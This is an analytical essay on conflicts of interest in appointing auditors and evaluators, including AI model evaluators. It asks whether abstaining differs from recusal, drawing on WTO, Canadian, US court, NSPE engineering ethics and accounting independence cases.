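# Whether abstaining removes conflicts of interest when external auditors and evaluators are chosen

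## What abstaining changes and what it leaves in place

A conflict of interest is a side interest or loyalty that could distort a judgement someone owes to others, and it is a standing problem for anyone whose job is to check someone else. Shareholders rely on external auditors, outside organisations that check a company's accounts or conduct against stated criteria and report whether the company meets them. AI developers work with external evaluators, outside organisations that test a model or review a developer's account of its risks. In both fields, the company being examined may choose the examiner, pay it, and decide whether to hire it again.

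People accused of bias in choosing an auditor or evaluator often say they will abstain. Abstaining means not voting on a matter, though the person may still discuss it. Recusal means not discussing the matter, voting on it or trying to influence those who decide. The standard at issue is independence, which means freedom from ties that could distort a judgement or that an informed outsider would expect to distort it. Engineering ethics boards have ruled both ways on whether abstaining is enough, and researchers have run experiments on how choosing and paying a reviewer affects the findings.

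### The steps of an appointment

An appointment involves several decisions. Someone nominates a candidate, and the same person or someone else makes the choice. Someone then pays the appointee, grants access to whatever needs examining, and approves or withholds publication of the result. When the term ends, someone renews the appointment or lets it lapse, and in many arrangements someone can dismiss the appointee earlier. The appointing party, meaning whoever makes the choice or has a decisive say in it, may hold one or all of these powers.

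Control over access gives AI developers strong influence over evaluators. Developers decide who gets into their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes from earlier research, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Funding is a separate source of influence with several parts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), on outside bodies that would verify AI systems, separates who pays from who evaluates, and treats collecting the funds and distributing them as two more problems. If every developer paid into a common fund and a third party distributed it, the money would still come from the industry, but no single developer could cut off funding to an evaluator whose report it disliked.

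Nominating and deciding end once the appointee takes the job, but payment, access, and control over publication, renewal and dismissal continue. Each is a structural tie, meaning a lasting link between the appointing party and the appointee that exists whether or not anyone votes.

Renewal has led to at least one open dispute. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization is a seven-member court whose judges serve four-year terms, renewable once. In May 2016 the United States announced that it would block a second term for one judge, Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, because it objected to his part in a series of decisions, according to Good Authority's *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization* (2016). American trade officials had also pressed to meet judges up for renewal while those judges were hearing cases involving the United States. Chang's six colleagues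 protested in writing. So did all thirteen living former members, who argued in a letter on the American Society of International Law's website that reappointment must not depend on the decisions a member took part in.

The notes to *United States Blocks Reappointment of WTO Appellate Body Member* (2017) report that the Trade Representative denied being motivated by unfavourable outcomes, and they add that the United States was not a party to all of the disputes in question. This gives the denial some support, but it also means that Chang could have abstained from every case to which the United States was a party and still given Washington grounds to refuse him.

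### Who steps aside

Three quite different people make the promise to step aside, and it is worth less from some of them than from others.

Some appointees sit on a body that decides about the party that appointed them. Governments, for example, appoint WTO judges and then argue cases before them. The problem comes from the appointee's position, so it persists from one matter to the next.

Another is a member of the selecting body who has a tie to a candidate. Washington State's Executive Ethics Board, in *Advisory Opinion 96-09A* (1997), gives the example of a physician on the state's medical disciplinary commission whose employer has bid for the commission's contract to evaluate doctors for addiction. Stepping aside can help a great deal here, because the other members have no such tie and can choose a contractor without the physician.

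The last case is an evaluator's employee who has a stake in the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. It recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose what they hold. Taking a shareholder off the team removes the conflict created by those shares. But if the developer also pays the evaluator, the whole organisation has a financial tie to the developer, and changing the staff doesn't remove it.

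### Abstention against recusal

Washington's rule for its board of registration for engineers and land surveyors clearly distinguishes abstention from recusal. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 196-09-131* (2025) applies to a board member who owns a beneficial interest in a person or entity facing a board action, or who is its officer, agent, employee or member. That member may not join the discussion, vote, or try to influence colleagues in either. A board action can be an investigation, an application, a request for a ruling or an award of money. *WAC 196-09-130* applies the same three prohibitions to contracts, sales, leases, purchases and grants.

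Both rules still let the member use general expertise to educate the others on the subject. In the physician's case, the Executive Ethics Board would let her explain what treatment programmes generally involve, but would keep her out of any discussion that applies the selection criteria to the bidders. That distinction is harder to maintain in a meeting than on paper, because a general remark about what good testing looks like may favour one bidder over another without naming either.

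The concession exists because the legislature wanted insiders on some boards. Washington law requires or permits these boards to draw members from particular professions or interest groups, but the Executive Ethics Board observed that a strict reading of the state's ethics statute might stop some of those people from serving at all. Recusal was the compromise, and the Ethics Board's model rules, which the engineering board's rule closely follows, also require a member who steps aside to tell the public why and staff to record it.

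These rules apply to a member's present interests. In another of the Executive Ethics Board's examples, a commissioner worked for a software company about nine months before the commission sought bids. She does not have to step aside, because the company had not yet bid when it paid her. The engineering board's rule, as written, also does not cover a member who merely owes a seat to the entity under discussion and needs its goodwill to keep the seat, because such a member is not its officer, agent or employee.

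The outcome of one Canadian case depended on the difference between abstaining and recusing. Annette Verschuren chaired Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a foundation that the federal government set up to fund clean technology. She also sat on the boards of two business accelerators, organisations that give young companies mentoring and other support. Both could nominate companies for the foundation's seed grants of $50,000 to $100,000, which required a nomination from an approved accelerator. When grants to their nominees came before the foundation's board, she usually declared the conflict and abstained. She argued in her defence that abstaining and recusing were equivalent because the grants were on a consent agenda, a bundle of routine items that the board passed in one vote with almost no debate.

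In the *Verschuren Report* (2024), Canada's Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner rejected this and found that she had broken the Conflict of Interest Act. A member with a conflict has to leave the room, because their presence may sway the others and colleagues speak more freely about an absent member's interests. In the *Opening remarks before the House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), delivered that September, the Commissioner said that recusal is "more than simply staying silent during a discussion or refraining from voting".

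The same investigation found that the accelerators' nominations and the foundation's internal review had in effect settled the grants before they reached the board, which approved the bundle unanimously every time. The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner concluded that Verschuren's abstentions made no difference to the result, and it is hard to see how leaving the room for the board's vote would have made any either. The Commissioner found no evidence that she had interfered in the earlier stages.

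Other jurisdictions have different rules. Californian officials with a disqualifying financial interest must disclose it and neither discuss the item nor vote on it, and certain of them must also leave the room unless the item is on the consent calendar, according to Western City's *Deciding When to Step Aside From the Decision-Making Process*. Canada's Commissioner insisted on leaving in that same situation. North Carolina has some statutes that forbid a local board member to vote, and a general one under which the member "may be excused", as the UNC School of Government's *Board Member Financial Interest* explains. City Ethics' *Withdrawal from Participation* criticizes the many ethics codes that define recusal as abstaining from the vote. Under that definition, an official who "recused" may have stayed at the table and joined the discussion.

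### An invented case

Suppose a government sets up a five-person panel to oversee AI developers. One developer can name a member, and a minister signs the appointment. The member serves three years and can serve a second term only if the developer consents. During her first term, she abstains when the panel votes on a contract for the government to buy the developer's model. A few months later, she takes full part in the panel's report on whether the developer tested that model properly.

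| Step | Who holds the power | Effect of her abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating her | The developer | None |
| Deciding on her appointment | The minister | None |
| Paying her | The government | None |
| Granting access to the model | The developer | None |
| Approving publication | The panel, after the developer removes trade secrets | None |
| Renewing her term | The developer must consent | None |
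| Deciding on the contract | The panel | One vote fewer |

Her abstention affects the vote on the contract but no step of her own appointment. Even in that vote, it changes the result only when her four colleagues split two against two, assuming the contract needs more yes votes than no votes and she would have voted yes. If three or more of them vote the same way, they decide the result whether or not she votes. If each of the four voted by coin toss, an even split would occur in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, or 37.5% of the time. On a board that always agrees, like the one in the Canadian case, it would never occur. If she speaks in the discussion before abstaining, she may still sway a colleague's vote.

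The test in cases of this kind is whether the appointing party can still reward or punish the appointee for what it reports after the abstention. Here it can, because the developer will read the report on its testing and then decide whether she gets another three years. Full recusal from the contract would have the benefit of giving her colleagues more freedom to talk, but the developer would still have that power.

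Removing the conflict requires changing the renewal step or who works on the report. The government could let the minister alone decide renewals, or limit every member to one term. Alternatively, the member could stay out of every report on the developer that named her. The developer would then have nothing to reward, but the panel would have only four working members for those reports. Each option has drawbacks. According to the notes to *United States Blocks Reappointment of WTO Appellate Body Member*, the United States opposed single terms at the WTO, arguing that member states remove judges who do the job badly by refusing them a second term. This is a fair objection to single terms, but a much weaker reason to let a party that the appointee has to judge decide whether to refuse renewal.

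### Why a tie is a reason for doubt

None of this shows that the panel member would slant her report. She might even write its harshest page. A structural tie gives outsiders a reason to doubt a judgement, but they would need other evidence to call it biased.

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this distinction in a case about a judge, *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009). A West Virginia jury had awarded $50 million against the coal company A. T. Massey. With an appeal expected, the company's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent together, and he won by fewer than 50,000 votes. Benjamin refused three times to step aside, and he joined the 3–2 majority that threw out the award. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that he should have recused himself. The majority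 saw similar grounds to fear bias when a man judges his own cause and when "a man chooses the judge in his own cause".

The majority asked whether the circumstances would tempt an average judge. It did not find Benjamin biased or question his own conclusion that he was impartial. It reasoned that a judge examines his motives in private and may misread them in good faith, and that nobody else can check the result. The majority relied on a 1927 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court disqualified a village mayor who tried liquor offences and earned extra pay only when he convicted. The extra pay in that case was $12, and the Court granted that many mayors would not let that sum affect them.

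The strength of a conflict also matters. The majority said that not every campaign contribution calls for recusal, and considered the size of Blankenship's spending relative to other spending on the campaign, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing, with the appeal pending. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, thought that a "probability of bias" was too vague to guide anyone, and Justice Scalia added that it would give litigants another tactic. They had a point about vagueness, since the majority named no threshold. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from a developer and one that gets 60% both have a financial tie to it, but only the second would have to worry about surviving if the developer cancelled its contract.

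The question about reward and punishment is easier to answer than the one the justices set themselves, because contracts, by-laws and terms of office usually settle it. But it covers fewer conflicts of interest, so a "no" removes one good reason for doubt and may leave others. Benjamin already had his seat, and the worry in his case was gratitude for past help, which no rule on renewal can remove. An appointing party may also pick someone who already shares its views, and then never need to reward anybody.

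## Engineering ethics rulings on members who abstained

Public bodies often want engineers as members, and many of those engineers also run firms that work for the same body or for people who need its approval. In the United States, the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) advises on such overlaps. The Board has let some engineers who stayed out of a decision keep both the public seat and the private work, but it has told others in seemingly similar positions to give one up.

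NSPE created the Board in 1954, after engineers asked how its general principles applied to specific circumstances. The society's president appoints the seven licensed members, and the Board has issued nearly 650 advisory opinions, according to NSPE's *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path*. Some of the cases are real and some are hypothetical. The Board offers its opinions as guidance, not legal advice, so their weight depends on the quality of their reasoning.

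NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 are available "solely for historic purposes" and may no longer be valid, because the society's Code of Ethics and the law have changed. The warning covers 69-13, 70-6, 75-7 and 79-4, since case numbers begin with the year. The Board still uses them. It discussed 70-6 and 75-7 at length in an opinion it approved in 2021, and Case 25-4, NSPE's *Future Consulting Offer During QBS Consultant Selection*, lists 69-13 among its references.

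### Two clauses of the Code

Under clause II.4.d of the Code, engineers who serve a governmental or quasi-governmental body as members, advisers or employees may not take part in decisions about services that they or their organisations offer or provide. Clause II.4.e forbids engineers to seek or accept a contract from a governmental body if a principal or officer of their organisation is a member of that body.

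Recusal satisfies II.4.d, but II.4.e applies whether or not a member recuses herself. Suppose an engineer owns a design firm and sits on a town council that wants a new bridge. She must stay out of the council's choice of designer under II.4.d, and II.4.e bars her firm from taking the job even if she took no part in the choice.

Section II.4.d bars engineers from "decisions" concerning their own services. Its predecessor, section 8(b), was wider and barred them from "considerations or actions". The Board relied heavily on the word "decisions" in Case 82-4, in which an engineer in private practice served as both county engineer and city engineer for a fee and also ran the city's block grant programme. As NSPE recounts in Case 90-7, the Board held that he could also sell services to the city and the county, because he had reviewed, recommended and overseen plans without taking part in "decisions"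 on his own services. But he could not judge, on behalf of the city or county, projects he had worked on for a private client. This reading of "decisions" is generous to the engineer, because a small council may simply adopt whatever its engineer recommends, much as the Canadian clean-technology foundation approved grants that earlier stages had in effect settled.

In Case 90-7 the Board concluded from these rulings that, in general, an engineer who only advises an agency may usually sell it services as well, but an engineer who belongs to the group that makes the final decision may not. Case 82-4 doesn't quite fit this distinction. One of the questions NSPE lists for that case is whether a member of local boards may serve those boards through his private firm. The Board answered yes, noting no sign that he had tried to influence them. That answer is hard to reconcile with II.4.e.

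### Cases in which staying out was enough

NSPE's *Conflict of Interest* opinion in Case 75-7 is the one later opinions cite most often on this point (many of the Board's opinions share that main title). John Doe was a civil engineer who mainly did topographic surveys and designed water and sewer systems. He also sat on a commission that decided which private owners and developers received water and sewer permits, and its decisions could determine whether a project succeeded. The commission approved connections for a new private facility, and Doe did extensive survey and design work for the facility while still a member. When members of the public complained, he answered that he had abstained from the discussion and the vote.

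The Board held that Doe had acted ethically because he had recognised a potential conflict and stayed out of the decision, and nobody had established that he influenced the permit. The Board added that he could not have taken work resulting from the permit if he had voted for it. It also said that, even though he abstained, he would have had to refuse the work if there was "any showing to any degree" that he had influenced the decision, even for purely altruistic motives.

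Those conditions bring Doe's conduct close to full recusal, but they can't rule out private influence. A conversation with a fellow commissioner in a car park leaves no record, so the lack of evidence of influence is only weak evidence that there was none. The facts also seem hard to reconcile with the Board's own test, which requires that reasonable people not even suspect that an engineer's action on a public body was meant to bring him profit. Members of the public evidently did suspect it, and the Board never explained why they were unreasonable.

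The Board cited Case 70-6 as support. It concerned a partner in an engineering firm who was also a state legislator. His committee recommended money for local projects against air pollution, the legislature appropriated it, and his firm then applied to a town council for one of the projects. The Board allowed this because the council made the award and he was not a member of it. It considered any influence his position gave him over the council "too remote to disqualify the firm". However, this engineer had not abstained from anything. The Board did not object to his help with the appropriation, whereas a vote for the permit would have disqualified Doe from the work. The cases may differ because the appropriation went to communities across the state and the permit to a single owner, but the Board did not make that distinction.

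The Board went further in a case about a storm drainage board. The index in the reference guide from NSPE (2019) lists it as Case 79-4, "Public Advisory Board", so it dates from 1979. Engineer A, a principal in a consulting firm, chaired the drainage board, which advised a city council. When the council needed a design, city staff collected qualifications from interested firms, the drainage board reviewed them and made a recommendation, and the council chose. Engineer A had always told the city to leave his firm out. Then city staff asked the firm to apply along with others, and the council members, city attorney and city manager all told him this would be proper if he took no part in the drainage board's review.

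The Board agreed. In its opinion, published by NSPE, it noted that the council, on which Engineer A did not sit, would award the contract, so the predecessor of II.4.e did not apply. His full disqualification from the drainage board's work on the selection satisfied the predecessor of II.4.d. The Board thought he had done everything he could short of withholding his firm's services or giving up his civic role.

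Even if the chairman abstained, the remaining members of the drainage board would be ranking his firm against its competitors, and he would return to chair a later meeting. The board also recommended improvements to the system, so he helped shape demand for the kind of work his firm sold. The opinion addresses neither problem. Its best defence is that the council knew about his tie to the firm and could disregard the board's recommendation.

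### Cases in which it was not

Case 85-2 is the easiest of the rulings against an engineer. A county hospital board owned a hospital and hired a private company to run it. Engineer A, a principal in a local firm, sat on the company's board of directors and took part when it chose his firm for engineering and surveying work at the hospital. NSPE's *Conflict of Interest* opinion found his conduct unethical under both clauses. Although the company wasn't a governmental body, NSPE's Board reasoned that it was doing a public body's job, and that governments could otherwise free engineers from the Code just by privatising a service.

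The Board said it might have decided differently if the county hospital board had chosen the firm or agreed to the choice. Because Engineer A had taken part, the Board did not need to decide whether recusal would have made the contract acceptable.

Later accounts are unclear on this point. In Case 90-7, the Board incorrectly described the engineer as a director of the county hospital, then a few lines later correctly described him or her as a director of the private company. Someone who read only the first description would think the Board had barred a member of the owner's board from a contract awarded by somebody else. That would be a much stricter precedent, and it is close to the situation on which the Board had declined to rule.

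Ten years later, the Board did take a position that strict in the college trustee opinion (NSPE Case 95-6). The federal housing department had awarded money to a medium-sized city, which had agreed to build a college library with it. A trustee of the college wanted to be considered for the engineering work, which the city would contract out. The Board accepted that he would have no part in the decision but still held that it would be unethical for him even to be considered, because he was "too close to the city and could influence their decision".

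The trustee opinion's argument is only a few sentences long, and its central premise is an assumption that the trustees and the city's leaders "must have a very close relationship". In Case 75-7 the Board had asked for some showing of influence, but here it treated the possibility of influence as enough. The Board did not mention the drainage chairman, who advised the city council itself and so had at least as close a tie to the people awarding the contract. It did cite Case 92-5, in which an engineer had helped persuade the federal government to pay for a courthouse and then wanted a subcontract on it. That was acceptable because his organisation had no influence over who got the work. Of the two rulings on a contract that a city awards, the trustee opinion is the more weakly reasoned but the more current. It postdates 1980, so NSPE's warning about historic opinions does not apply to it.

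Case 14-11 is directly about recusal, and the Board discussed it in far more detail. A county and its Industrial Development Agency each planned to pay $50,000 for a study of a business park site. The county would lead the project and sign the contract, and it was considering a proposal from ABC Engineering. Engineer A was part owner of ABC and sat on the agency's board. He planned to recuse himself from discussions and decisions about the study, and said he would have resigned if the agency had been the lead. The county attorney saw no need for him to resign.

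In NSPE's *Conflict–of–Interest Recusal Relating to Jointly Funded Site Development Study*, the Board called recusal "ethically insufficient". It treated the joint venture of county and agency as a governmental body on which Engineer A served, so Clause II.4.e applied. He could either leave the agency's board or turn down the contract.

A minority of the Board thought Engineer A had done nothing wrong. He had disclosed everything, his part-time seat brought in little of his income, and he had taken legal advice. These points bear on his honesty, which nobody had questioned. The minority quoted the clauses on disclosure and on taking part in decisions but did not address II.4.e, which decided the case. A weakness in the majority's position is that Engineer A sat on the agency's board, while the contract was with the county. However, half of the study's budget would come from the agency he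 helped to govern, and his absence from a meeting would not change where his firm's fee came from.

### Who decides that a member must step aside

In all of these cases the engineer knew about the conflict, and in most of them everyone else did too. Case 19-5 begins before the engineer knew of a conflict. A public utility board appointed Engineer A, who had his own firm, to a committee that would select an engineer for a sewer project. Engineer B, who competed with him in the same area, then applied. Engineer A, who was not bidding himself, gave Engineer B a low score, and the utility hired the highest-ranked candidate, Engineer C.

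NSPE's *Conflict of Interest* opinion in the case, approved in January 2020 (NSPE, 2020), declined to judge the low score. It held that Engineer A had to make every disclosure the utility's rules required, and that the utility's selection board would then decide whether he must recuse himself. This means the member doesn't make the decision, but it works only if the others know enough to decide and do so before scoring starts. They would also need to remove him from the whole selection, because if he had abstained only from scoring Engineer B, he could have produced the same result by giving everyone else high marks.

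In Case 18-2, a board member of a technical society urged it to sign a deal with a journal publisher and strongly resisted any look at competing offers. He never disclosed his private agreement with the publisher, which would make him chairman of another journal's editorial board if the deal went through. The Board held that he owed the society full disclosure before any vote, and that he should have recused himself or, if appropriate, resigned. Abstaining at the end would have achieved almost nothing, because he had already spent several meetings arguing against the alternatives. The American Society of Civil Engineers likewise tells board members to disclose a conflict and then withdraw from deliberations it may influence, not just from the vote (ASCE, 2016).

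An earlier, stricter version of the Code told engineers to avoid conflicts of interest altogether. In Case 69-13, decided under that version, the Board considered an engineer who had inherited land in an area where his firm was to recommend a water and sewer system. It ruled that he had to sell the land before taking the work or decline the work, even if he told the client about the land. The Board admitted that this was harsh but thought it necessary "so long as men are in their motivations somewhat lower than angels".

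Critics called the strict version unworkable, and NSPE replaced it with a duty to disclose. NSPE's *Conflict of Interest* opinion in Case 97-4 (which NSPE's website mislabels with the title of Case 79-4) describes the change and compares Case 69-13 with Case 85-6, where the newer rule produced the opposite result. In Case 85-6, an engineer studied a possible highway spur near his home, told the state about the house, and recommended building the road after the state did not object. The Board found this acceptable.

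The same opinion includes two complaints about disclosure. A client may not understand the conflict or may be colluding in it, and the engineer can leave a judgement he ought to make himself to somebody else. Both complaints seem right, and both apply to the drainage chairman, who relied on the approval of city officials. Neither disclosure nor abstention can remove an interest, as selling the land did in Case 69-13.

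### "Simply too close"

NSPE's *Conflict of Interest* (2021), the opinion in Case 20-3, contains the Board's fullest argument about holding two positions at once. A governor appointed two engineers to a state licensing board with six engineers and one public member. Engineer A was also a director of a state engineering organisation that had been lobbying the licensing board and the legislature to improve the rules on continuing professional development. She had not made the organisation's presentations herself, but her fellow directors had discussed the lobbying at their meetings. Engineer B chaired a committee of a national engineering organisation that proposed changes to the accreditation criteria for engineering degrees.

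The Board saw no conflict for Engineer B, because state licensing boards have no authority over those criteria. It told Engineer A to resign as a director of her organisation if she wanted to serve on the licensing board. The Board argued that directors typically take an oath to represent their members, while licensing board members take one to uphold the law, so anyone who holds both positions has a direct conflict if the organisation lobbies the licensing board. She could still be an ordinary member of the organisation.

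In Case 20-3, the Board looked to Case 75-7 for precedent and said that Engineer A's position most closely resembled John Doe's. It concluded that, "in the words of Case 75-7", her involvement "is simply too close". Those words appear in the published opinion, but they come from one member's statement, which NSPE printed after the conclusion under the heading "Additional Views", and are not part of the Board's holding. In Case 20-3 the Board also called that statement a dissent, although the member agreed with his colleagues that the facts showed no conflict of interest. He thought Doe should resign anyway, because so much of Doe's work depended on the commission that accusations were almost certain to continue. In the 1979 drainage case, the Board had correctly described the statement as an additional comment from one member.

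In Case 75-7, the closest precedent, the Board allowed an engineer to keep his seat after he stayed out of one matter. Applying that ruling faithfully would have let Engineer A do the same. Even the additional view does not apply well to her, since it was based on how often Doe's conflict would come up. The majority in Case 20-3 did not say how often the licensing board would consider rules that her organisation was promoting, and it might be once in several years.

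The majority's other argument does not depend on the precedent. Doe had a private interest that arose when a permit could bring him work, whereas a director owes her organisation loyalty at all times. She would know its lobbying plans while serving with the people it lobbied, and leaving the room would probably not stop that knowledge from influencing her. NSPE is a membership organisation, so the Board's ruling might be inconvenient for organisations like its own.

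Five people signed the majority opinion and three signed the dissent, for a total of eight, one more than the seven seats that NSPE describes. The dissenters used a textbook definition by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, which says that a conflict of interest requires both a duty to exercise judgement for someone and a side interest that could threaten that judgement. They accepted that Engineer A had the duty but denied that she had a side interest, because both of her boards served the public and the Code asks every engineer to support professional development. They said she should disclose her position and practise "recusal from the vote" if the licensing board took up a rule that her organisation was advocating.

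That assumes an engineering organisation and the public always want the same training rules. They often may, but engineers have to pay for and attend the courses, and the public does not. The dissenters' remedy is also ambiguous, because recusal from a vote, taken literally, only means abstaining.

### The argument from scarce expertise

The Board has worried from the start that strict rules would drive engineers out of public service. In Case 70-6 it said that disqualifying the legislator's firm would keep engineers in his position from ever serving on public bodies. In Case 75-7 it spoke of "very thin and difficult lines", a passage the dissenters in Case 20-3 later quoted. The argument is strongest for small towns. In Case 74-2 the Board let a municipality's consulting engineer also sell it design services through his firm, because many small communities could not afford a full-time engineer.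 The minority in Case 14-11 believed that hundreds of American communities still had similar trouble getting good engineering advice.

The problem is surely real in some places, but it justifies less than the people who raise it think. II.4.e lets engineers sit on public bodies but makes their firms choose between the seat and that body's contracts. A town loses something it can't replace only if the same person is both the best available member and the best available contractor. In the drainage case, the city was inviting several firms. In Case 14-11, the minority offered no evidence that the county lacked alternatives to ABC Engineering. In Case 75-7, the Board accepted that engineers might lose some private work through public service, and regarded this as part of being a professional.

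Intermediate measures are also possible. In Case 90-7, a town retained an engineer part-time to advise it and review requests for proposals, and his firm's private clients sometimes submitted plans to the town. The contract required others in his firm to prepare those plans. The Board accepted this arrangement and acknowledged that some communities have no other professionals nearby. It also recommended that the parties agree in advance to bring in outside consultants if a dispute arose, which a town may be able to afford even if it can't replace its only engineer.

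The additional view in Case 75-7 makes the opposite point, that Doe would be of little use to the commission if he abstained from everything that might relate to his future work. Suppose the commission hears 200 applications a year, and half are for projects that might later need a surveyor or sewer designer. If he stays out of all 100, the commission loses its sewer expert on the applications where it needs one. If he stays out of only the five where he already expects an offer, he votes on the other 95, and under the Board's rule he must then refuse any work that flows from the permits he voted for. Each vote could therefore lose him a client, so he has most reason to abstain when the project is large.

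Both arguments are about the value of expertise, and both apply to the member who often has conflicts. He is the member the body most needs to keep, but also the one it will hear from least if he follows the rules, so in his case recusal loses most of the expertise it was supposed to preserve.

### What separates the cases

| Case | What the engineer did | Who made the award | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
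| 70-6 | Took part in the appropriation | Town council | Firm may take the work |
| 75-7 | Stayed out of discussion and vote | Private client | Engineer may take the work |
| 79-4 | Would stay out of the review | City council, advised by his board | Firm may apply |
| 85-2 | Took part in choosing his firm | His own board | Unethical |
| 95-6 | Would have no part in the decision | City | May not be considered |
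| 14-11 | Planned full recusal | County, with half the money from his agency | Resign or decline the contract |
| 20-3 | Had not made the lobbying presentations | No contract involved | Resign from one of two boards |

Who made the award explains more of these outcomes than the engineer's conduct does. In Cases 70-6, 75-7 and 79-4, someone other than the engineer's own body chose him, and the Board allowed the work even though one of the three engineers had taken an active part in the earlier stage. In Case 85-2 his own body made the choice, and in Case 14-11 the Board in effect decided that it had. The college trustee is the exception, and the Board reached that result by assuming that the city and the college were close enough to count as one.

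How direct the benefit is mostly follows from this. The engineer in Case 85-2 was helping to send his own firm a fee, while Doe's benefit depended on a private owner's later decision to hire him. But an indirect benefit can still be large. The land in Case 69-13 might have gained far more from a new sewer than any firm would earn by designing it. Doe's client might also need the commission again and see an advantage in hiring one of its members. The Board asked whether Doe's seat might have been a factor in his selection for the work, but dropped the question for lack of evidence.

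Evidence of influence is the test the Board applied least consistently. The Board required some evidence in Case 75-7 but presumed influence in the college trustee's case. In Case 14-11 it needed no evidence, because II.4.e applies whether or not anyone was influenced. This approach is the easiest to apply, because an outsider can look up who sits on a body and who holds its contracts.

In its holdings, the Board has given the least attention to how often a conflict recurs, although this determines whether recusal is practical. A member can stay out of a single permit or study and then return to ordinary business with little lost. But a commissioner whose livelihood depends on the permits his colleagues grant has the same conflict at the next meeting, as does a director whose organisation keeps lobbying. The colleagues who decide in such a member's absence also know that the member will be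 back, and they may want the same courtesy when their own interests come up.

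## Rules for financial auditors: when removing a person is enough

The engineering Board judged each case on its facts and sometimes changed its test between cases. Financial auditors, by contrast, have a written method with specific rules that show fairly clearly when a firm can deal with a conflict by taking one person off an audit, and when it has to end the tie or drop the client.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an international code for accountants, which Britain's Association of Chartered Certified Accountants includes in its own code of conduct. The current text is in IESBA's *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). Changes on sustainability reporting and the use of outside experts take effect in December 2026, according to IESBA's *Now Available* (2025).

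### Identify, weigh, address

An accountant first looks for threats, meaning circumstances that could compromise her objectivity or another professional duty. She then judges whether each threat is at an acceptable level. If one isn't, she can remove the circumstances that create it, apply a safeguard, or decline or end the work. An action counts as a safeguard only if it effectively reduces the threat to an acceptable level. If the facts change, she has to reconsider.

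Suppose an audit manager's brother takes a job in a client's accounts department. The firm could take her off the audit, which removes the source of the conflict. If he keeps the books of only one overseas subsidiary, the firm might instead leave her on the team and have someone else audit that subsidiary. If he becomes finance director, he is responsible for nearly everything in the accounts, so dividing up the work would achieve very little.

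IESBA sorts threats into five categories:

| Threat | How it distorts judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The accountant has something to gain or lose | She has a direct financial interest in the client |
| Self-review | She relies on earlier work by herself or a colleague without assessing it properly | She reports on how well a financial system works after installing it |
| Advocacy | She promotes the client's position until her objectivity suffers | She lobbies for legislation on the client's behalf |
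| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes her too sympathetic | She has worked on the same client's audit for many years |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters her from being objective | The client threatens to dismiss her over a disagreement |

Taking the accountant off the audit solves the problem in the first four examples if nobody else at the firm has the same tie. It doesn't solve the problem in the last example, because the client can threaten her replacement too.

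A threat is at an acceptable level if a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the accountant was meeting her duties. This person need not be an accountant but must know enough to weigh the facts impartially. The test covers appearances as well as the accountant's actual state of mind. But the third party is imaginary, so the accountant has to work out what such a person would think, which is not much better than the private self-examination that worried the Supreme Court in the West Virginia judge's case.

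The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a similar test in its Rule 2-01, but the SEC itself applies it. Under the general standard, quoted in the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, the SEC will not recognise an accountant as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge impartially "on all issues encompassed within the accountant's engagement".

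An audit firm has little room for recusal because the standard requires it to be impartial on "all issues" in the audit. If it can't be impartial about a client's inventory, it fails the standard for the whole audit, whereas a member of a public board can abstain on one contract and vote on the next.

### Auditors inside the body they audit

Many government auditors work for the same government they examine. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets standards for them in the Yellow Book, therefore recognises a "structural threat". *Structural Threat*, an entry in the dictionary of the exam-preparation company Becker, defines it as the threat that an audit organisation's place within a government entity, combined with the structure of the entity it audits, will affect the organisation's ability to work and report objectively.

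The training blog Yellow Book CPE (2024) gives the example of American counties where the audit staff report to an official called the County Auditor. They may have to audit that official's own activities, and he could stop them from telling the county's board of commissioners what they find. Replacing the entire audit staff would not help, since their successors would report to the same official. In many larger counties the staff report directly to the commissioners, so the official cannot suppress a report about himself.

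Under the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026), government auditors can count as independent of the government that employs them if voters directly elect the head of their audit organisation, or if a legislative body appoints the head and can remove that person. Someone else may appoint the head if the legislature confirms the appointment and removal is subject to legislative oversight or approval.

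According to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), when a law requires a government auditor to be a voting member of an entity's board or management committee, no safeguard can reduce the threat to independence to an acceptable level. As worded, the standard applies to any such voting member, so an auditor who abstained from every vote would still face that threat. This edition is the current one and applies to financial audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

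### Ties that end when someone leaves the team

Family ties are the clearest case in which removing a person can be enough. Under IESBA's code, an accountant may not work on an audit if her spouse or dependant is a director or officer of the client, or has significant influence over the preparation of its accounts. The same applies if the relative held such a position at any time in the period under audit. The firm can keep the client as long as she is not on the audit team.

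When an auditor's parent, sibling or adult child holds one of the same positions, the firm has more choice. It can take the auditor off the team or keep her away from the relative's area of responsibility, but it must judge whether keeping her away is enough.

Similar rules apply to past employment. Someone who was a director of the client during the period under audit can't join the audit team, because she would be checking accounts that she was partly responsible for. If she left before that period began, the firm considers her old position, how long ago she left and her role on the audit. Having another accountant review her work may be enough.

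The prospect of a job with the client can also create a conflict of interest. A team member who starts negotiating for one must tell her firm, which can then remove her from the team or have someone review her significant judgements. Removal is the better remedy, because a reviewer sees the judgements she recorded but may not notice a question she decided not to ask.

All of these measures are closer to recusal than to abstention, because none allows the conflicted accountant to do the audit work and leave only the signature to a colleague.

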